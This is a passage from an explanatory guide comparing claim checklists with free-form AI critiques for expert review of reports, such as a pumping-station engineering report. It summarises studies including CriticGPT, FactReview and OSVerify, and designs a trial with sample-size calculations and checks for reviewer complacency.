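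An expert needs time to write the checklist and can't include anything she doesn't think of. A model can draft one from source documents, but with the false alarms that Wanner and colleagues found. The training method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist to reward coverage and a separate reward for truthfulness. It bases its rewards on verified knowledge that the original model could already express, so the checklist would omit facts that model didn't know.

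Claim-by-claim checking misses source claims that the text omits. The interface tested by Martin-Boyle and colleagues displays these omissions, but there can be too many to show. MontageLie's sources average 4,202 words and its summaries 259, so the summaries must leave out most of what the sources contain. The checker should show only omissions that could change the conclusion. For Harrow Lane, that means searching the city's files for anything that limits how much water the station can discharge. The search will still miss the pipe's capacity if nobody has filed it.

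Checking 120 claims for conflicts two at a time means checking 7,140 pairs. If the checker wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of them, the engineer gets about 71 false alarms. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) makes the same objection to checking every pair, and adds that checking pairs misses conflicts that only appear among three or more claims.

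Checking claims in fixed groups, such as one per chapter, takes less work but misses conflicts between groups. The method of He and colleagues asks a model whether a whole set of claims is consistent and, if not, splits the set in half. If each half is consistent by itself, the method keeps one half as background while it narrows down the other. If the model made no mistakes, finding *k* conflicting claims among *n* would take a number of questions roughly proportional to *k* × log *n*. Finding four among 120 would take a few dozen questions, although real models do make mistakes.

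He and colleagues then delete as few claims as possible to restore consistency. In their tests, this preserved many more valid claims than asking a model to judge the whole set at once. A reviewer should see the conflicting group before anyone deletes part of it, because removing any one of the four wiring claims, even a true one, would end the conflict.

*Questions about the whole document.* A reviewer could ask:

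- Does the text answer the question that the city asked?
- What missing fact would reverse the conclusion, and has anyone looked for it?
- Does the order or wording suggest a cause that no row supports?
- Does the conclusion keep the conditions given earlier in the text?

Answering these questions requires reading the full text, and the MontageLie results are a reason not to leave the answers to a small model. If an engineer with one hour spends 14 minutes on the questions and the list of required content, she has time for seven fewer two-minute checks of verified claims. At the 3.4% error rate in the earlier example, those seven checks would have found about one error in every four reports. The questions and the list are a better use of her time if they reveal a gap as serious as the missing pipe in more than one report in four.

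## Checklists and free-form critiques compared

A free-form critique can cover anything, including what the text leaves out, so a critic who reads the report on the new estate can object that it ignores the pipe. But the critic may also overlook the pipe or complain about a problem that doesn't exist. Most of the evidence for free-form critiques comes from two OpenAI experiments, which measured how much the critiques helped people. The evidence for checklists is newer and harder to interpret.

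### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

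They then asked annotators to list as many different flaws in a summary as they could. Some annotators worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness. They could adopt any critique with a click. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, or very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, and the annotators had no time limit.

The summaries were written by the model, by people doing their best, or by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. For all three kinds, annotators with critiques reported about 50% more flaws and took hardly any longer. Because annotators might have been accepting bad critiques, the people who had hidden the flaws checked whether annotators had found them and whether their other complaints were valid. The first three rows of the table cover the summaries with hidden flaws, and the last two cover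 the model's summaries.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model's summaries that drew a complaint | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The share of valid complaints hardly changed, so the number of invalid ones must have risen too, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Annotators still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and the largest increase was in minor ones.

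Most of the model's critiques pointed out something the summary had left out, and claim-by-claim checking misses these omissions. But the critic had an easier job than it would at Harrow Lane, because it could see the whole passage. A critic that sees only the engineering report would have to know or guess that the pipe matters.

Saunders and colleagues also compared the model's ability to recognise a flawed answer with its ability to explain the flaw. Their measurements suggest that even large models left relevant knowledge out of their critiques. If that still holds, a reviewer can't assume an answer is sound because the critic raised no objection, even where the model could have detected the problem. A checklist might elicit more of this knowledge because it requires a verdict on every claim, but the experiment didn't test that.

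### Critiques of code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer code rather than summaries. They trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. A critique consisted of quotations from the code, each with a comment on what was wrong.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that the errors were known in advance. They described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that a critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

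CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who didn't know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human one more than 80% of the time, and 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

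The models' critiques also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people's did. The chance of including the real bug rose with a critique's length, as did the chance of including a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how strongly their system favoured long critiques, but each setting that caught more real problems also produced more false ones.

Adding a person improved the trade-off between comprehensiveness and invented bugs. In one condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than people produced alone. CriticGPT alone did not do as well on both measures at any length setting.

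The contractors achieved this mainly by removing bad comments. They added new ones less often, so they probably tended to miss the bugs the critic had missed. This resembles overreliance on a verified mark, except that the reviewer is relying on the critic having looked everywhere.

CriticGPT also reviewed a large set of ChatGPT's training answers, most of them not about code, that a first annotator had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT, since the 24% includes only answers it had flagged. About three in four flags uncovered nothing serious, which is a lot of wasted checking for an expert.

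Both experiments compared having critiques with having no help. They also used short texts, with summaries of up to a paragraph and typically small pieces of code. An annotator can read such a text in full and use the critique as a second opinion, but an engineer reviewing a 200-page plan may read little beyond what the critic mentions.

### FactReview's reviewer study

The most direct evidence for a claim list comes from a study in which Yue and colleagues gave FactReview's reports to peer reviewers. The study used 36 papers: 16 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, 8 papers written by AI systems, and 12 drawn from two journals and a set of recent papers.

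Ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience wrote 108 reviews, 36 in each of three conditions. For each paper, one student worked alone, another had a report from the general-purpose agent Codex, and a third had FactReview's report. Review time ran from opening the paper to submitting the review, so it included reading the report and checking evidence. Adjudicators who didn't know which help a student had received then matched the submitted problems to a list of known issues.

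| | Alone | With Codex's report | With FactReview's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known issues found per paper | 5.6 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Minutes per paper | 95.6 | 33.7 | 24.8 |
| Minutes per issue found | 17.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

A student working alone is in effect writing a free-form critique, so the study is good evidence that these students found more with a claim list than unaided. Several features of the study make it hard to tell whether they would also have found more with a claim list than with a model's critique.

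Codex received the same verification instructions as FactReview and extracted a similar number of claims, so its report was probably organised around claims too. If so, the students were comparing two claim-by-claim checks of different quality, and nobody in the study had a model's free-form critique.

The evidence in the two reports also differed. Across all 300 test papers, FactReview flagged 76.4% of the known issues and Codex flagged 70.6%, a rate about 8% higher for FactReview. In another test, Yue and colleagues put both systems' findings into the same format and hid the systems' names. Students then checked the evidence for findings that human reviewers hadn't made. They accepted 84.6% of FactReview's and 72.9% of Codex's, a rate 16% higher for FactReview. Multiplying the two advantages gives about 26%, while students with FactReview's report found 32% more issues than those with Codex's.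 The calculation is rough, but better evidence, rather than layout, could explain most of the difference.

FactReview's report also contains more than a checklist. It opens with a summary of the most important problems, followed by a list of claims with the flawed ones first. Each flawed claim comes with a description of the problem, worded so that the reviewer can raise it directly. A student could write much of a review from these parts without reading the rest of the list.

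As in FactReview's other tests, the list of known issues may favour the system, because annotators built it from claims that FactReview had extracted. A student who found a real problem outside the list got no credit for it. However, FactReview also found more of the specific concerns that human reviewers had raised in public reviews of 222 papers (74.6%, against 68.3% for Codex), and this lead was about the same size as its lead on the list.

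### Twelve seconds per claim

The 60 papers from which Yue and colleagues drew their sample contained 7,300 claims, or about 122 each. In 24.8 minutes, a student had about 12 seconds per claim, even without spending any time reading the paper or writing the review. The students can't have checked every claim, and most of the "Supported" ones probably got no attention.

Students with FactReview's report don't seem to have used all the claims it flagged either. Yue and colleagues don't give a separate count of known issues in these 60 papers, but their totals imply a minimum. The full dataset had 3,050 issues. Annotators gave only 1,683 claims in the other 240 papers a status other than "Unverified", so even if all of those were issues, the 60 papers had at least 1,367, or about 23 each. FactReview flagged 77% of the issues in the 60 papers, which is at least 17 per paper. The students submitted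 9.4, so they passed on at most a little over half of the real problems it had flagged, and possibly much less.

They may have left out minor problems on purpose, as a sensible reviewer would, or they may have stopped reading once they had enough for a respectable review. In the first case the omissions are probably harmless, but in the second the eleventh problem on the list could be the one that floods the pumping station.

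The issue count and the time don't measure how many false problems the students reported, or how often they accepted a faulty claim marked "Supported". A student who copied the top of FactReview's report without checking anything would have scored well on both measures.

Working through the claims unaided isn't a realistic alternative. In a separate task, students listed each paper's claims themselves and gave each one a status. They found 68.3% of the claims and labelled 53.6% of those they listed "Unverified".

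### The same answers as text and as claims

Shi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of format, because their participants judged AI answers either as ordinary text or with the same content also broken into lists of claims. Each of the 160 participants compared five pairs of answers in each format and chose the more helpful one. They chose correctly 61.6% of the time with ordinary text and 66.3% with the claim lists, compared with 50% for guessing. Among participants who weren't fully certain of their choice, the gain was 6.4 percentage points.

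The claim lists therefore produced one more correct choice in every 21 comparisons. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer, so each additional correct choice took more than six extra minutes.

For several reasons, this is only indirect evidence about claim checklists:

- The claims had no marks and no evidence attached.
- A choice counted as right if it matched the preference recorded in an existing dataset, so the study measured agreement with other people's taste and not whether participants noticed false statements.
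- The researchers removed questions that needed professional knowledge, including "What is a logical fallacy?", while a checklist is meant for experts.
- The interface also greyed out less relevant claims and drew links between similar ones.

In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the greying. With a group this small, these differences could easily be due to chance.

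Some participants preferred plain text for simple questions. One participant who liked the claim lists warned that, with them, "you do not read the text as a whole".

### Checklists in software inspection

Software engineers compared reading with and without a list decades before language models could write reports. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, had 48 graduate students look for faults in documents that specify what a program must do. The students worked in teams of three and read in one of three ways:

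- *Ad hoc.* Readers got a general description of the kinds of fault to look for and relied on their own judgment.
- *Checklist.* All readers got the same list of detailed questions, taken from checklists used in industry. One asked what happens if input arrives faster than the system can process it.
- *Scenario.* Each reader got a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of faults, and the team's procedures together covered several classes.

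One document described a water-level monitor and had 42 known faults in 24 pages. The other described a car's cruise control and had 26 in 31 pages. The faults had arisen naturally while people wrote or adapted the documents.

Readers with scenarios found a larger share of the faults than either other group, but readers with checklists did no better than ad hoc readers. In a second paper, *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and got the same result. One weakness is that teams that began with scenarios had to use them for both documents, so their better results may simply reflect greater ability.

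*An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) reports a similar outcome for program code. Reviewers using a tool that let them work from different places found as many defects, spent as much effort and raised as many false alarms with a checklist as without one.

An inspection checklist contains questions that apply to any document of a certain kind, while the rows of a claim checklist come from the document itself. So the inspection trials can't settle whether claim checklists work, but they are a reason not to assume that every checklist helps.

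Porter and Votta attribute the result to checklist questions that were too general and gave readers no method for answering them. They also argue that everyone on a team sharing one list looks for the same things. A good row in a claim checklist is closer to a scenario, because it gives the reviewer a specific task, such as comparing a stated pump capacity with the flow tests.

Yue and colleagues' own tests of FactReview support the same conclusion, though they involved a machine checker. It found 70.4% of the known issues when it applied the same questions to every paper, and 77.0% when it chose its checks to suit each paper's claims. Adding more checks for secondary claims raised this only to 78.3%, and the checker marked slightly fewer sound claims as supported.

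The general questions do have one advantage, which is that they can help a reviewer find omissions that a list of the text's own claims can't show. The faults in the inspection trials included missing functions and missing information. At Harrow Lane, asking what happens when water arrives faster than the station can discharge it would lead the engineer towards the pipe.

### Proposing errors and testing them separately

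A critic searches freely, while a checker tests one statement at a time. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, combine the two in OSVerify, a system that decides which AI-written mathematical solutions are worth an expert's time. It works in four steps:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and then splits each of those in two, unless a part is already simple enough.
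2. It searches the whole solution and then each part for possible errors. For each one, it names the faulty claim or step and explains why it might invalidate the solution.
3. A second process, the *validator*, tests each proposed error and decides whether it is not real, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats this judgment 16 times.
4. The system takes the proposed error that the validator most often judged serious. If the share of "serious" judgments reaches a threshold, it rejects the solution.

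The model sees the full solution even when it is searching one part, which avoids the errors a checker makes when it sees a claim without its context. It also searches the whole solution, so it can find problems in the overall argument.

Applied to the report on the new estate, the second and third steps might produce this list:

| Proposed error | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The report ignores the pipe that all the pumps empty into. | The pipe carries at most 560 litres a second, and the inflow could reach 630. | serious |
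| The pumps can't move 900 litres a second together. | Flow tests confirm 300 litres a second for each pump. | not real |
| The peak inflow in 2019 was 538 litres a second, not 540. | The inflow log gives 538. | minor |

A checklist made only from the report's claims could never include the first row. The second row shows why the test is necessary, since in an ordinary critique the engineer would have to refute that complaint herself.

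Nie and colleagues expected a named error to be easier to judge than a whole solution because the validator doesn't have to search for it. They measured this with AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On research-level problems, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging proposed errors.

These two figures describe different sets of items. Some proposed errors may have been obviously false, which would make them easy to rank. The results for complete solutions are better evidence because both methods sorted the same items. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones. In the voting method, the model judged each whole solution 16 times.

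| Problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam university competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, competition level | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research level | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If 10 of 100 solutions are valid and the Putnam rates apply, voting leaves the expert about 65 solutions to read, and OSVerify leaves about 36. Both keep nine or ten of the valid ones.

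The extra computing OSVerify uses compared with a single judgment doesn't explain its advantage. When each method could use about 128,000 tokens per solution on the Putnam problems, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of the invalid solutions, while voting rejected 41.4%. However, Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the same solutions they measured the results on, so someone who has to set a threshold in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

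They also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which reported solving a central problem in an area of mathematics. It found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after corrections, and a reader who cared only about the final theorem might never have noticed the errors.

None of these tests measured whether people judge errors more easily when the errors are named. The work of contractors using CriticGPT offers some evidence that they do, since the contractors removed invented bugs well enough to beat the model's own trade-off between catching real bugs and inventing false ones. But a specific, well-argued complaint can persuade a reviewer to reject something true, much as citations persuaded physicians to accept wrong answers. The engineer should therefore see the evidence for each test as well as its result.

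Used as a review aid, OSVerify's list would contain only possible errors. Because it has no verified rows, it can't falsely reassure a reviewer about any particular claim. But it also doesn't show which claims the checker confirmed, so she would have to check any claim that matters to her decision from scratch.

### Which format suits which review

None of these studies gave reviewers the same findings once as a claim checklist and once as a free-form critique. The choice between them therefore rests partly on evidence and partly on inference:

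| Situation | Better choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer must account for every factual statement. | Claim checklist | Inference: a critique doesn't record what the critic checked and found sound. |
| The text is long, and records exist that could settle most of its claims. | Claim checklist | Yue and colleagues' students found more issues in less time, though better evidence may explain most of the lead over Codex. |
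| The main risk is an omission or a weak argument. | Critique | Most of the critiques in Saunders and colleagues' experiment concerned omissions. |
| The reviewer can read the whole text closely. | Critique | Both OpenAI experiments used short texts. Some of Shi and colleagues' participants preferred plain text for simple questions. |
| False complaints would waste scarce expert time. | Critique with a separate test of each complaint | Nie and colleagues measured this with models. McAleese and colleagues' contractors did the testing by hand. |

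The mix of errors matters as much as the length of the text. Suppose a reviewer with a checklist catches 70% of false claims but no omissions or faults in the argument, while with a critique she catches 45% of each kind of error. The 70% is the earlier estimate for a reviewer using a mediocre checker, and the 45% is the share of hidden flaws that Saunders and colleagues' annotators found with help.

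If a report has nine false claims and no gaps, a reviewer finds about six errors with the checklist and four with the critique. If it also has five gaps, she finds 6.3 errors with either format, and with more gaps than that, she finds more with the critique. These figures come from different tasks, so the exact number of gaps at which the formats tie means little. But a careful writer with good sources tends to make few false claims, so the remaining errors are more likely to be gaps. As AI systems get better at stating facts correctly, critiques may become more useful relative to checklists.

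A single omission can also matter more than all the false claims, as it does with the pipe. An engineer who can use only one format per document should choose the critique for the report on the new estate and the checklist for an inventory of the station's equipment.

For most long reports, she would do better with both a checklist and a free-form critique. The critic could receive the finished checklist and look only for problems that no row covers, including any that arise when several rows combine. In the first Harrow Lane example, it would point out that the failed inspection leaves the station without a spare pump. A second process would then test each complaint and add it to the checklist with its evidence.

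The order in which she reads them could matter, because the contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments seldom added their own. That is another reason for her to list what the report must cover before she reads anything else. If the critic then raises five complaints and each takes two minutes to check, her review takes ten minutes longer.

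## Testing a checklist before relying on it

Researchers could test whether the format itself helps by running one checker over a set of reports and presenting its findings in two ways. One group of reviewers would get a claim checklist, another would get a free-form critique, and a third would work unaided. The FactReview study couldn't isolate the effect of format because its two aids differed in findings as well as layout.

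The critique has to raise every problem on the checklist, cite the same evidence and add nothing else. For example, if the checklist includes the problem that the Harrow Lane report ignores the pipe, the critique should include it too. Verified claims are harder to match, because a critique normally leaves them out. The researchers can accept this as a difference between the formats, but they should give both groups the same folder of source documents.

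The reviewers should be people who approve such reports for a living. Each could review three different reports, one in each condition. Yue and colleagues balanced the order of the conditions across their students so that practice and tiredness affected each condition about equally.

### Choosing the errors

Researchers can't tell what a reviewer missed unless they know where the errors are, so they need to plant some. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers to test AI reviewers. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters, and each type had three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error was a small mismatch between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100. The team spread each paper's errors over three copies so that no copy had unnaturally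 many, and kept a fourth copy clean to measure false alarms.

Some of the errors planted to test a checklist must be omissions, because a trial with only false statements would favour the checklist. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy for the AI reviewers, so he made harder errors, partly by deleting text. Together, the reviewers then caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

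Both studies warn that planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by first studying the mistakes AI research agents made, including misattributed citations, reversed causes and findings stretched to cover other fields. They then altered true claims in the same ways.

The trial should also keep the natural errors in its reports. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both natural and planted errors to test an AI checker. People judged 316 possible mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 published papers, to measure how often its flags were right. The paper used 90 planted errors to measure how many the checker missed, because nobody has a complete list of the natural ones.

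### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Errors found, by severity | The share of known minor, serious and decision-changing errors that appear in the submitted review |
| False alarms accepted | Wrong complaints from the aid that the reviewer repeats |
| False claims accepted because of a verified mark | How often checklist reviewers approve faulty claims marked verified, minus how often unaided reviewers approve the same claims |
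| Total minutes | Time from opening the report to submitting the review, including reading the aid |
| Errors outside the list | Known errors that the aid doesn't mention, including omissions |

The third measure subtracts the approval rate without the checklist because unaided reviewers miss errors too. If 70% of checklist reviewers approve such a claim and 50% of unaided reviewers do, the marks account for about 20 percentage points.

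Chanda and colleagues measured two rates that would also suit the trial. When physicians were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. Ideally, both rates would be close to 100%. To measure them, researchers need the reviewer's judgment before she sees the mark. Giving that judgment first may make her more careful, so researchers should measure these rates in a separate session.

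### How many reviews

Suppose that reviewers find 50% of the errors with the critique, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 65% with the checklist. Each known error in each review provides one *error judgment*, which records whether the reviewer found it. The number of judgments needed per group is

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates, 0.50 and 0.65. The value *a* = 1.96 sets the *significance level*, the risk of reporting a difference when there is none, at 5%. The value *b* = 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. The result is 7.85 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) work through the same figures in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* and add that another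 standard method gives 170.

The formula applies only to independent judgments, but careful reviewers tend to find more errors than hurried ones. The *within-review correlation* measures this dependence. At 0, knowing that a reviewer found one error doesn't help predict whether they found the next. At 1, every reviewer finds either all of the errors or none. With *m* errors per review and a correlation of *r*, the researchers multiply the sample size by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For ten errors and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1.9. The trial then needs about 317 judgments per group, which takes 32 reviews, or 96 reviews for three groups.

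Other assumptions give quite different numbers:

| Change to the example | Reviews per group |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| 20 errors per review | 25 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 62 |
| Detection rates of 55% and 65% | 71 |
| Detection rates of 60% and 65% | 279 |

Doubling the errors saves only seven reviews per group and makes the reports less realistic. The last row may be closest to an actual trial, since Naqvi and colleagues warn that two active teaching methods usually differ much less from each other than from no teaching. A trial with 32 reviews per group could easily miss a modest advantage of one format over the other.

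According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, the simple design effect also assumes the same number of errors in every review. It ignores differences in difficulty between reports. Using 32 different reports, each reviewed once in every condition, would keep a few unusual ones from determining the result. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests estimating power by simulation for small trials. At two hours each, the 96 reviews would take 192 hours of expert time, so a developer or a group of cities is more likely to run such a trial than one city alone.

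### A harder baseline

An expert without a checklist can still ask a chatbot about the report, so a checklist has to beat reviewers who have a chatbot, not just unaided ones. Two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) show how hard it can be to improve on simple access to a model.

In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. All could question GPT-3.5, which answered three of the four correctly. Half first read the model's arguments for both options.

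In the second, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was also right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. A separate group of ten people did the research without AI.

| Study | Help | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversation with the model | 69% |
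| 1 | Conversation and arguments for both options | 73% |
| 1 | None (the model's own answers) | 75% |
| 2 | Model's answer and web research | 74% |
| 2 | Model's answer, web research and suggested points | 73% |
| 2 | Web research only | 73% |

Neither form of extra help significantly raised overall accuracy. In the first study, participants mostly deferred to the model, so their scores stayed close to the model's. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, but it was wrong on only one question in four.

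In the second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming any part of an answer made people trust its conclusion more. Experts also thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Similarly, forty verified checklist rows about pumps might make an engineer more confident in a recommendation that none of them supports.

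The trial therefore needs a fourth group, whose members can discuss the report freely with the model that produced the findings. It should also record how well the model's marks do without a reviewer. Researchers in AI oversight use the term *consultancy* for a conversation in which one model argues for an answer and a person judges it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments in which people judged less accurately in consultancy than when they watched two models debate. But the experimenters had assigned the model the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In the checklist trial, the model should defend whatever it concluded.

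Experts may gain more from help than these participants did, because they have knowledge that the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either the model or people alone. They found signs that participants had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The advantage of having knowledge the model lacks shrinks as models improve, so a result from one model may not hold for its successor.

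### When the answer key is wrong

The trial also needs an answer key for the natural errors, and experts make mistakes when they write one. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' test scored only 60.8%, although they had published in the fields they were checking and knew that their full pay depended on hidden test claims. Of the 143 test claims with known answers, 120 were faulty, so calling every claim faulty would have scored 84%. Their score means they accepted between 28% and 47% of the faulty claims, yet they reported high confidence.

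Asking a second expert doesn't always help. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first annotator, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in AI-written medical notes at a rate of 6.2%, while the company's automated reviewer found them at a rate of 24.4% in the same notes. Some of the extra errors could be false alarms, but an answer key from the clinicians alone would probably have left out many real errors.

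The specialists did much better once Huang and colleagues had them re-audit disputed labels. Each round had four steps:

1. A checker judges every claim and compares its verdicts with the current labels.
2. Where they differ, it submits its verdict with reasons and evidence.
3. An expert compares these with the reasons on file and changes the label only if the new case is stronger.
4. The researchers publish the changes as a new version and only then score the checker against it.

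In the first round, when the checker was right and the experts were wrong, the experts corrected 80% of their labels. When the experts were right and the checker was wrong, they kept the correct label in 19 of 23 cases. Both were wrong about 16 other claims, and the experts corrected none of them. Re-auditing finds only errors that somebody disputes, so further progress depends on stronger checkers. Later rounds took less expert time than the first, and all three rounds together took about a third of the total.

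In the trial, the challenger should be a different system from the one that wrote the aids, or the key could contain some of the same mistakes as the aids. The experts who settle disputes shouldn't know which group a review came from. If a reviewer reports an error that isn't in the key, the experts should examine it before anyone counts it as a false alarm.

### Warning signs in daily use

Even after a successful trial, reviewers may grow careless once the checklist becomes routine. The software can record three signs of this.

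An engineer who approves report after report without opening a source is probably relying on the checklist's marks. She has less need to open sources when each row already shows the decisive passage, so the city should check whether she opens them for the claims that matter most to her decision.

If reviewers check a long run of verified claims without overturning one, either the checker is unusually good or the reviewers aren't really checking. Even good checkers make mistakes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims that an automatic system had accepted and found five wrong. The sample deliberately included claims that a second AI judge disputed, so the estimated error rate for all accepted claims was lower, at 3.2%. At that rate, 100 careful checks of randomly chosen claims would find no errors only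 about 4% of the time, and 200 checks almost never. The city can test whether reviewers are checking by putting a false claim with a verified mark into a practice report.

Claims the second judge disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen claims. The city should therefore worry much sooner if reviewers overturn none of the verified claims that a second checker disputes than if they overturn none of a random sample.

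*Reviews are too short for the list.* A checklist of 120 rows with 40 words each takes about 20 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so an engineer who approves it in eight minutes can't have read it all. That is fine if she was supposed to check only the 24 most important rows and the record shows this. If the record lists all 120 as reviewed, the city should shorten the list or give her more time.
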